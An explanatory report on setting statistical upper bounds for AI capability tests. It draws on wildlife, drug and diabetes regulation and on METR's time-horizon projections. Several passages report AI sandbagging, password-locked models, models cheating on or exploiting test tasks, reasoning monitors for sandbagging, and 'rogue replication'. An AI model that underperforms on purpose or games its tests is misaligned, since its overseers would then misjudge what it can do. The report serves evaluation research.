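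The biologist Paul Wade published the method in 1998, as Punt, Siple and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties*. He simulated populations that surveyors counted every few years, with a typical error of either 20% or 80%. Each survey led to a new limit, and the simulated fisheries then killed about that many animals, with random variation. Wade found that the 20th percentile met his two goals. A population that started at 30% of the number its habitat could support had to have a 95% chance of recovering within 100 years to the size at which it grows fastest in absolute numbers. One that started at that size had to have a 95% chance of still being at that size after 20 years.

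The table shows what the choice of percentile means for a dolphin population with an estimated 10,000 animals, if half the maximum growth rate is 2% a year and the recovery factor is 1.

| Typical survey error | Annual limit, 20th percentile | Annual limit, 2.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 169 | 136 |
| 80% | 111 | 50 |

The 20th percentile is a one-sided 80% bound, yet it achieved the 95% goal. One reason is that the goal concerns the population after decades of surveys, and each survey gives managers a chance to correct the limit. The confidence level of a single bound therefore need not match the confidence a regulator wants in the outcome. The scientists chose the outcome first and then found the percentile that produced it. They did not start from a judgment of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. By the cost formula, an 80% bound would imply that a miss is only four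 times as bad.

They also kept sampling error separate from bias. They chose the percentile using simulations without bias and with the recovery factor set to 1. They then simulated surveys or death counts that were wrong by a plausible amount to decide how far to reduce the recovery factor. Wade found that 0.5 was low enough, and the workshop chose 0.1 for endangered species. An AI developer could do the same by using U only for sampling error and stating a separate margin for weak elicitation. This would also prevent the double counting described earlier.

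Some workshop members objected that a single percentile for all species would be needlessly strict in some cases. A competing proposal would have calculated a separate percentile for each combination of growth rate and survey error. The workshop recommended the single percentile, which is also easier for outsiders to check.

Scientists use a standard growth rate for each group of animals unless they have good evidence for another. The workshop proposed a 5% significance level for evidence that would raise the rate and 20% for evidence that would lower it, because overestimating the rate harms the animals more than underestimating it. It also agreed that a limit should shrink by 20% of its original value each year once the latest survey is more than five years old, reaching zero when the survey is ten years old. A bound on an AI model's capability could expire in a similar way, since users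 keep finding better ways to use a model after it is tested.

Later simulations have supported the decision to treat bias separately. Punt and colleagues found that the two survey faults that most affected whether populations recovered were bias and a tendency for estimates to fall more slowly than the real population. Scores on a saturated AI test similarly rise more slowly than the models' real ability, and no choice of percentile corrects for that.

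### Ten milliseconds for the heart

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's lower chambers contract and electrically reset. A long QT interval can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. This disturbance often affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, even among users of drugs that companies withdrew because of it. Cases seldom occur in drug trials, so regulators rely on the QT interval as a warning sign, much as AI developers rely on test scores.

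The 2005 guideline E14 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, asks companies to run a study in which the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drug's largest average effect excludes 10 milliseconds. Regulators are concerned about a smaller effect, of about 5 milliseconds. If the bound reaches 10 milliseconds, the drug's maker has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, but the drug is not banned. Under the cost formula, strict bounds are better when a false alarm has such mild consequences.

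The drug's effect rises and falls after each dose, so researchers measure it at several times and compare the largest average with the limit. This biases the result upward, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has inflated. Suppose a drug lengthens the interval by 4 milliseconds throughout the day, and researchers measure it at ten times with a standard error of 2 milliseconds. At any single time, the upper bound would reach the 10-millisecond limit in about 9% of studies. If the errors are independent, at least one of the ten bounds would reach it in about 60% of studies. The real figure would be lower, because errors in the same patients are partly correlated. Even so, taking more measurements would make a harmless drug more likely to fail.

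AI developers introduce the same bias when they try several prompts or tools and report only the best result. But an attacker could also use the best prompt, so the highest true success rate is often what matters. The tester can remove the bias by finding the best prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on a fresh set.

ICH (2015), a revision of its official questions and answers, accepted a different analysis. Researchers relate the change in the QT interval to the drug's concentration in the blood, using data from all doses and times. They then use the fitted relationship to predict the effect at the highest concentration that patients are likely to have. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval for that prediction, which is also a one-sided 95% upper bound, must be below 10 milliseconds. This analysis produces a single estimate, so researchers don't have to pick the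 largest of many. Companies can also use data from early trials and may avoid a dedicated study. However, the result depends on the fitted relationship being right, as METR's time horizons depend on the shape of its curve.

E14 studies normally also include a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study does not detect that effect, a reassuring result for the new drug is weak evidence. An AI tester could similarly run a dangerous-capability test on a model already known to have the ability, to check that the test detects it.

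### Two limits for diabetes drugs

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became concerned that new drugs for type 2 diabetes might damage the heart. *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), its guidance document for drug companies, recommended comparing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between patients who did and did not take the new drug. The decision depended on the upper bound of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio.

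| Upper bound on the risk ratio | What the guidance recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | run a larger trial before applying for approval |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | approval possible, but usually with a further trial afterwards |
| below 1.3 | a further trial generally unnecessary |

This rule sets two limits for the upper bound, both at the same confidence level. The looser limit lets companies answer the most urgent question quickly. If a drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are equal in size, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes and deaths in total for a 90% chance of bringing the upper bound below 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of bringing it below 1.3. An AI developer could similarly use a looser limit for release to a few vetted customers and a stricter one for general release.

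The guidance warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound were below 1.8. The whole interval would then lie between about 1.25 and 1.8, which would be good evidence of harm, but a rule based only on the upper bound would still pass the drug. The same can happen with AI models if L is well above the level at which some harm begins. A regulator can guard against this by also limiting the point estimate.

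By March 2020, no completed trial had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked arteries. Some had found that the drugs reduced cardiovascular risk, a benefit the trials had not been required to look for. FDA had approved two of these drugs, empagliflozin and liraglutide, for preventing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

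In October 2018, FDA asked its outside advisers whether to keep the policy. They voted 10 to 9 in favour of ruling out an unacceptable risk for every new diabetes drug, whether or not earlier trials had shown a warning sign (FDA, *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2019). They did not agree on the limits of 1.8 and 1.3, but most wanted to replace the two steps with something simpler. Many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would require about 256 events by the same calculation.

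FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) went further and dropped the general limits. It withdrew the 2008 document and instead recommended minimum amounts of testing, including 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. A company might still have to rule out a particular risk if there was a specific reason for concern.

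This change fits the Bayesian reading of the cost formula. After a decade of trials without a harmful result, the probability that the next drug of this kind is dangerous is lower than it seemed in 2008, so a regulator needs less evidence to clear it. A fixed confidence bound doesn't reflect that experience. The 2008 guidance doesn't derive its limits from costs either, although its two-sided 95% interval corresponds to a cost ratio of 39 to 1.

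### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FDA's diabetes trials measured harm directly by counting heart attacks and deaths. An AI developer measures an ability that may or may not lead to harm, so L remains uncertain even if U is exact. The QT interval is a closer parallel because it is also an indirect measure, but regulators could study drugs that had already caused fatal heart rhythm disturbances, and no such cases exist for the gravest dangers from AI.

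The good safety record of earlier diabetes drugs was relevant to new ones because the newer drugs were not designed to be more dangerous. AI developers build each model to be more capable than the last, so a series of harmless models is weaker evidence that the next one will be harmless. A regulator that relaxed its confidence level after several clean results could be doing so just as the risk increased.

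The 80% bound for marine mammals depends on managers being able to correct mistakes. If a limit is too high, surveyors can notice the population declining and managers can reduce the catch. A bound that is adequate for a model the developer hosts may be far too lax for one that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies.

Wade could simulate outcomes because biologists understand roughly how whale and seal populations grow. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how AI capability leads to harm. Simulation can therefore show how often a test result is wrong about an AI model's capability, but not yet which error rate would keep harm within a chosen limit. Some AI models have also exploited bugs in their tests, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

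### Three triggers for small agents

One direct comparison of the three rules comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that predicts during a run whether an agent is about to act unsafely. The monitor assesses the agent's current behaviour rather than its general capability, but the decision has the same structure as the decision to restrict a model.

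The monitor groups similar situations using the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. The record of groups visited so far goes into a random forest, a set of decision trees that each estimate the probability of a violation. The average of their estimates is the point estimate, and the spread gives a 95% interval. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three triggers, which raised an alarm when the upper bound, the point estimate or the lower bound reached 50%.

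They tested the monitor on three standard tasks, with 1,000 runs of each. In Mountain-Car, an agent drives an underpowered car up a hill and must not cross the left edge of the track. In Cart-Pole, it balances a pole on a cart that must stay near the centre. In Highway Driving, it must steer through traffic without colliding. The table gives the average step at which each trigger raised the alarm before a violation, followed by the number of false alarms.

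| Task | Upper bound | Point estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | step 21, 2 false alarms | step 33, 1 false alarm | step 44, 1 false alarm |
| Cart-Pole | step 41, 11 false alarms | step 49, 2 false alarms | step 57, none |
| Highway Driving | step 4.0, 46 false alarms | step 4.2, 40 false alarms | step 3.6, 38 false alarms |

Zolfagharian and colleagues concluded that the upper bound was the best choice in their tests because it gave earlier warnings with a limited number of extra false alarms. At the same confidence level, though, the trade-off differed greatly between tasks. Their conclusion is convincing for Mountain-Car, where the upper bound triggered the alarm about 12 steps earlier than the point estimate and caused only one more false alarm. In Cart-Pole, the alarm came about 7 steps earlier but there were nine more false alarms, which may or may not be worthwhile.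 In Highway Driving, the upper bound caused six more false alarms and gave almost no extra warning time.

In any given run, the lower bound cannot reach 50% before the upper bound does. The lower-bound trigger was nevertheless the fastest on average in Highway Driving, so the averages must cover different sets of runs. The lower-bound trigger probably missed some of the violations that were slow to become apparent.

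The upper-bound trigger predicted every violation in the first two tasks but only 40 of the 59 collisions in Highway Driving, even though, according to Zolfagharian and colleagues, the true probability had only a 2.5% chance of being above the bound. The interval cannot support that claim. Its width is proportional to the spread of the trees' estimates divided by the square root of the number of trees, so a forest with 100 times as many similar trees would have an interval a tenth as wide, without any new information about the agent. The interval measures the precision of the forest's average, not how far that average may be from the truth, so even a 99.9% version would not reliably catch the collisions that the trigger missed.

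These agents are tiny by current standards. The method also does not carry over directly to language-model agents, because they do not normally produce Q-values. OpenAI now monitors what its models write as they reason instead, but such a monitor still needs a trigger. If it gives a well-calibrated probability of harm, the developer can apply the cost formula directly, without an interval. If a violation is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the monitor should stop the agent at a probability of 5%, far below the 50% that SMARLA uses. The developer would first have to check on past runs that about one in 20 of those given a 5% probability ended in a violation.

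## Why true capability can exceed the upper bound

A confidence level covers only the errors that the calculation includes. The exact bound on a pass rate accounts for chance in a limited number of attempts, and METR's intervals also account for the choice of tasks. Neither accounts for poor prompts, a compute limit that ends attempts too early, or a model that deliberately underperforms. A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, which is a lower bound on what it can do.

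Suppose the threshold for restricting a model is a 10% success rate, and a model succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts. The exact 95% upper bound is 7.6%, so the developer releases the model. Someone else then finds better prompts and tools that raise the model's success rate to 15%, about twice the bound and well above the threshold.

More attempts under the original conditions would not have helped. If the model kept succeeding 3% of the time, U would fall to 4.0% after 1,000 attempts and 3.3% after 10,000, moving further below the attainable rate of 15%. The 95% confidence level still holds for the success rate under the original conditions. But in a test of 100 attempts, U reaches 15% only if the model succeeds at least nine times, which happens in about 0.3% of such tests.

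### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and keep track of its work. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) summarises, models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed when testers elicit their abilities better. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, calls this problem the "evals gap".

The choice of scaffold can matter more than sampling error. In November 2025, METR used its own scaffold to estimate a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. With Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the preliminary estimate was under an hour, which is below the bottom of that interval, though the set of tasks was slightly different.

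Computing budgets also vary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than testers normally allow. The table shows the average gain for six models from tokens above the usual range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
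| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so tests at a fixed budget may underestimate ability by more with each generation.

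Other tests found little benefit from larger token budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely changed its success rate. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

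These results are compatible. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if it gains at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. At that minimum rate, doubling the budget adds only 0.3 points, which a test of ordinary size would not detect. A tester who wants to know whether the budget matters should try a tenfold increase.

If a model's score stays flat as it uses more tokens, it may still improve with more attempts. More tokens added almost nothing on HealthBench, but when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best, the share that reached a pass mark rose by 14 percentage points. Attackers gain from extra answers only if they can recognise a good one. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

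### Training and new techniques after the test

People can also train a model further if they can download it or the developer lets them fine-tune it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that elicits a capability from training that creates one. The first only makes the model more reliable at something it could already do, while the second expands what it can do. A higher score after training does not by itself show which has happened.

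Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts would record no successes about 90% of the time, and further training by an outsider might make success routine. In that case, the model already had the ability and the test missed it. If the training instead taught the model something new, the upper bound U may have been right for the model the developer tested, but it doesn't apply to the retrained model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider both possibilities, because the harm is the same.

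Very little training is sometimes enough to raise a model's score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. Some ordinary models, which had not been trained to hide their abilities, then scored higher.

Users also find better ways to run a model after its release, without changing it. Clean before-and-after measurements of one released model are scarce, but the history of FrontierMath gives an idea of how much this can matter. Testers first allowed 100,000 tokens per problem, and 1 million later became common. Raising the limit to 10 million improved scores by nearly 12 further points, using models that had already been public for three months to a year. U would not have included this gain if it had been computed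 at the usual token limit.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The formulas for U assume that the model's chance of success is the same in the test as in use, and a sandbagging model violates that assumption no matter how many attempts the tester runs.

Early experiments showed that models can perform below their true ability. Taylor and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models lowered their performance to resemble weaker systems, and other work from that year in which researchers trained models to do badly unless a prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to check that the ability is present but hidden.

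Taylor and colleagues used such models in a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. A blue team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three ordinary ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

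Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting the deception. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model, while training on other tests did not. Some ordinary models improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters little for an upper-bound rule, because the developer needs to know how capable the model is, whatever the reason for its first score, and can compute U from the score after training.

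The experiment offers limited reassurance about future models. Both underperforming models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. The remedy also requires correct answers to train on, which testers may not have for the most dangerous tasks.

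METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning and found no sign of it. Staff read 30 of them, and an automated monitor checked the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In earlier trials, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If the 51 transcripts were independent and the monitor worked equally well on real cases, the 95% upper bound on the share with visible sandbagging would be about 7%. Neither check would detect a model that underperformed without mentioning it in its reasoning, and METR calls its evidence on this point weak.

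### A model of late detection

All these failures make a test less likely to reveal an ability the model has. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work out how this affects a threshold on a scale of danger. They assume that a single number can describe how dangerous a model is and that tests never detect a danger that is absent. At each level of the scale, a sensitivity r measures how readily the tests detect danger. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound.

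The chance that the tests miss a model which has crossed the line is then

**P(miss) = exp(−total sensitivity between the line and the model's true level),**

where the total is the integral of r over that stretch. Just after a model crosses the line the stretch is short, so a miss is likely. As models become more dangerous, more tests apply to them and the chance of a miss falls.

The table shows the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing by the time models reach 10, the top of the scale. The sensitivities are illustrative and reproduce the paper's approximate results.

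| Sensitivity of the tests | Line | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every level | 5 | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.1 at every level above 6 | 8 | 82% |

In the last row, it makes no difference how well the tests work below level 6. Detection is late or fails when testers have few good tests just above the line, and Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause this shortage. Developers in a hurry spend less on new tests, and the tests for the most severe dangers are affected most. But if all the tests are above the line, nobody sees models approaching it.

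Bova and colleagues do not derive an upper bound, but their formula can be used to calculate one. If the tests' sensitivity, r, is the same at every level, the 95% upper bound, U, is the highest level detected plus about 3/r. Suppose the threshold for restriction is 5 and the tests detect danger up to level 3. With a sensitivity of 2, U is 4.5 and the developer can release the model, but with a sensitivity of 0.5, U is 9 and the developer has to restrict it. Now suppose the sensitivity is 2 up to level 6 but 0.1 above it. If the highest level detected is 5, U is about 16. The scale ends at 10, so the tests cannot rule out even the highest level.

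Unlike the ordinary bound, this one accounts for how good the tests are, but nobody knows r. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that r would be difficult to infer from them. One way to estimate r might be to give testers models with known hidden abilities, as Taylor and colleagues did, and count how many they find, but five models per contest are far too few for such an estimate.

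### Stronger elicitation and developers' assurances

The obvious remedy is more rigorous testing. Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The Code's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a change in user access or computing budget, which could catch some improvements after release.

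Testers with a few weeks will have difficulty matching a misuser who may have years. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than Google DeepMind's own testers. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the attacking team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Capability testers could likewise use larger budgets, fine-tuning and a version of the model that does not refuse. These steps raise the measured score, but testers still cannot rule out a better method.

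Outside testers can also ask the developer what they might be missing. METR sent OpenAI a checklist early in its two-week assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table lists some of OpenAI's answers, as METR summarises them, alongside the errors they help rule out.

| OpenAI's assurance | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically | weak elicitation |
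| Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | hidden ability |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | undetected sandbagging |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute | an unexpected jump |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | other mistakes |

Most of this information is available only to the developer. During the assessment, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should repeat its tests. METR could not have learned this from any calculation based on the first results. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that answers to a similar checklist increased METR's confidence in its assessment of GPT-5.

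METR did not verify the assurances independently, and the assurances cover only what OpenAI knew at the time. The word "drastically" also doesn't rule out techniques that improve performance moderately, which may be enough to move a model past a nearby line. Suppose a 95% credible bound leaves a 5% chance that the model is past the line if every assurance is true. If there is also a 5% chance that a false assurance conceals a model past the line, the total chance is nearly 10%. A developer who wants to keep the total at 5% needs a stricter bound or some way to check the assurances.

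### Giving the safety margin a number

A safety margin can cover some of the gap that remains after better testing. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the Code requires developers to "quantify the safety margin" before release, taking into account past gaps in evaluations and the risk that safeguards fail. METR's (2025) example framework, which is based on the Code, calls for "appropriate safety margins". Neither phrase specifies how large the margin should be.

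Developers' policies can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the developer promises more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The review calls for details, such as which later enhancements the developer considered and what forecasts it made to check that the buffer was wide enough.

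A developer could base the number on how far earlier tests fell short. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets raised scores by 11.9 points on average, with a reported spread of 10.4 points. Suppose that spread is a standard deviation, gains follow a bell curve, and a new model scores 20% at the usual budget with a standard error of 4 points. Without a margin, U is about 27%. To allow for a larger budget, the developer adds the average gain in full, because it is a known bias, and then combines the two uncertainties:

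**U = 20 + 11.9 + 1.645 × √(4² + 10.4²), or about 50%.**

On SWE-Bench Pro, where the average gain and its spread were both about 0.3 points, the same calculation leaves U at about 27%. A single margin for all tests would be either far too small for one benchmark or needlessly large for the other. Six models are also a small sample, so the true uncertainty is greater than this calculation implies.

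When success is rare, a margin in percentage points makes little sense, and a developer can multiply the odds instead. The rise from 3% to 15% in the opening example multiplies the odds of success by 5.7. To allow for a gap of that size with a 10% line, the developer would need an ordinary U below 1.9%, which takes 156 failures in a row instead of 29. A model that succeeds 1% of the time in the test, and could reach only about 5% with better elicitation, would still have a 79% chance of at least one success in 156 attempts, which would lead the developer to restrict it unnecessarily.

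The margin should depend on the quality of the elicitation. A developer that has already used large budgets, good tools and fine-tuning can justify a smaller margin, because its testing has closed part of the gap between measured and true capability. This corrects a flaw in the plain upper-bound rule, which rewards a developer for repeating a poor test. But a margin based on past gaps allows only for the kinds of improvement that someone has already measured, and the gains from a new technique could exceed it.

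### When tests overstate ability

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. METR writes that AI agents "rarely perform as well in real-world scenarios as they do in benchmarks", so it treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. These bounds reflect a judgement about which way the estimates err, and they have no confidence level.

METR bases it partly on an early 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. METR also mentions agents that solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

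This evidence is stronger for ordinary software work than for deliberate attacks. Reviewers can reject code because it is hard to maintain, but that may not matter to a criminal who needs it to work only once. However, an agent operating illegally must avoid detection, and METR expects that to require more reliability than its benchmarks do.

Overstatement doesn't cancel weak elicitation, because the two gaps have different causes and need not be the same size. The developer should account for weak elicitation in U and for the difference between a test and a real attack in L. The earlier derivation of L from tolerated harm already allowed for that difference, since a test score of 10% meant a 5% chance of success in a real attack, the regulator's limit. A developer who also reduced U because real attacks are harder would count the same difference twice. If success in real attacks stays at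 half the test score, the model that reaches 15% with better tools gives attackers a 7.5% chance of success, which is above the regulator's limit.

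## Projecting the upper bound to future models

A safety margin allows for what people may later get the tested model to do, but it does not cover the next model, which the developer may already be using. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described that coding model as "instrumental in creating itself", so OpenAI's staff had been working with versions of it before its release. Outsiders learn about such models late. METR, for example, publishes time horizons only for public models, and testing one typically takes at least one or two weeks.

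Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that needs six months has to start when the upper bound projected six months ahead reaches L, even if the present model is far below L. The forecast is still a poor reason to restrict the present model, because that model cannot do what its successors might.

METR made such a forecast in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and defend the resources they need to operate without people. Either could happen before a release, so METR tried to bound what OpenAI might develop over the following six months. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had covered further improvements no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR switched to calendar time because it decided that this definition was circular,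 since it capped the same improvements that METR was trying to forecast.

### From 2 h 42 min to 13 h 25 min

METR started from the horizon it had measured for the model, 2 hours 42 minutes (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), and projected an upper bound in four steps.

1. It resampled its task data many times. From each resample, it estimated both the model's present horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years.
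2. It dated the present horizon 60 days earlier, since OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
3. It extended each resample's growth rate from that earlier date into the future.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

For April 2026 this gave 13 hours 25 minutes.

METR estimated the horizon and the growth rate together, which matters because their errors are correlated. A resample with many long tasks that the newest models happen to do well on raises the estimate of the current horizon and tends to steepen the trend. If METR had sampled the two independently, high values would have coincided less often and the upper bound would probably have been lower.

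The 60-day shift raises every later projection by about 22% if horizons double every seven months, and by about 58% if they double every three months. METR chose the 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information, which METR says supports its final conclusion, but outsiders cannot check that information.

The horizon would have to double about every three months from the shifted starting date to get from 2 h 42 min to 13 h 25 min by the end of April. If it started from the top of the interval, 5 h 50 min, doubling every six months would be enough. The bound therefore allows for either fast growth or a present model much stronger than estimated, but not for both in full, which would have produced a horizon of more than 30 hours.

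METR considered other ways of extrapolating and believed that most would give an upper bound below 20 hours if the trend held. It used 20 hours as its ceiling, which is about 50% above the calculated bound. This extra margin is a judgement and has no confidence level.

That margin is small compared with the effect of some scoring choices. METR had found seven faulty tasks in its suite and 14 attempts in which the model cheated. Removing the faulty tasks would have raised the estimate to 3 h 28 min, and also counting the cheating as success would have raised it to about 5 h 15 min, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR wrote that even this "still seems far from concerning", which is reasonable for the model it tested. But if the projection rose in proportion, it would reach about 26 hours in April and pass the ceiling. METR had good reasons for its scoring, since the cheating was unambiguous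 and it had looked for faults only in tasks that the model failed, but the 20-hour ceiling depends on that scoring.

### Why METR judged 20 hours to be too low

A model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled programmer longer than that. METR's examples of such tasks include rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of noughts and crosses. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far below this level. METR gave it and an earlier version two software projects of more than 20 hours each, and they failed all five attempts at both.

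METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or around 5 hours at the ceiling. Agents would then fail at day-long tasks more than a fifth of the time. The ratio turned out to be lower for at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

METR argued that the need to review AI-written code limits how much agents can speed up AI research. It thought that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting this code takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it. If review takes exactly 10%, researchers become at most ten times as fast, even if the AI writes code instantly. A greater speedup would require agents to work almost without supervision, and METR doubted that agents with such a high failure rate could do so. For rogue replication, an agent would have to carry out much more complex operations while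 police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. In both cases, METR added that agents do worse in real settings than on its benchmark.

This reasoning makes it plausible that 20 hours is below the danger level, but METR did not say where that level is. Its conclusion requires only that the level be above 20 hours. If the projection had been 30 hours, a regulator could not have used METR's argument to decide whether to act.

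### Doubling times of seven, four and three months

If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, then after T months it is

**h × 2^(T/d).**

The table applies this to the best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and to the upper bound of its confidence interval, without the 60-day shift. The last column gives the present horizon that would grow to 20 hours in six months.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | From 2 h 42 min | From 5 h 50 min | Six months from 20 hours |
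|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 4 h 53 min | 10 h 34 min | 11 h |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 7 h 38 min | 16 h 30 min | 7 h |
| 3 months | 4 times | 10 h 48 min | 23 h 20 min | 5 h |

Suppose L is 20 hours and safeguards take six months to build. If horizons double every three months, a developer that follows the upper bound has to start building them when U reaches 5 hours. U had already passed 5 hours in November 2025, when it was 5 h 50 min. If horizons double every seven months, the developer can wait until U reaches 11 hours.

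METR's November result did not show which row applied. The new model's horizon fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, and within the 95% intervals of both.

The rate also depends on the tasks and years the analyst includes. When METR (2026) introduced its new task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth over half a year from about 3.2 times to 4.1 times, with no change in the models. With data from 2023 onwards, the doubling time on the new suite was 131 days, which implies growth of 2.6 times over the same period. A policy that relies on a projection therefore has to fix the starting year as well as the task suite.

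### What OpenAI released by April 2026

METR later published time horizons for three more OpenAI models released before the end of April 2026. It has none for GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April.

| OpenAI model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | not published |

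The highest of the three estimates is about 6.5 hours, less than half the projected 13 h 25 min, though the true horizons could be longer than estimated.

The comparison is slightly inexact because METR made the projection on its old suite and measured these models on the new one. On the new suite, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 3 h 57 min, 46% higher than in the November report. Raising the projection by the same percentage gives almost 20 hours, which is even further above the measured models' horizons. OpenAI's horizon grew from 3 h 57 min in November to 6 h 34 min, the best published result by late April, a pace that would double it about every seven months. A strong result for GPT-5.5 would imply faster growth.

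METR's projection treated cheating as failure, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.4's 5 h 42 min. Smith also reported 13 hours for GPT-5.4 with cheating counted as success, which is just under the bound. But a projection that counted cheating as success would have started at about 3 h 48 min and, scaled proportionally, ended near 19 hours.

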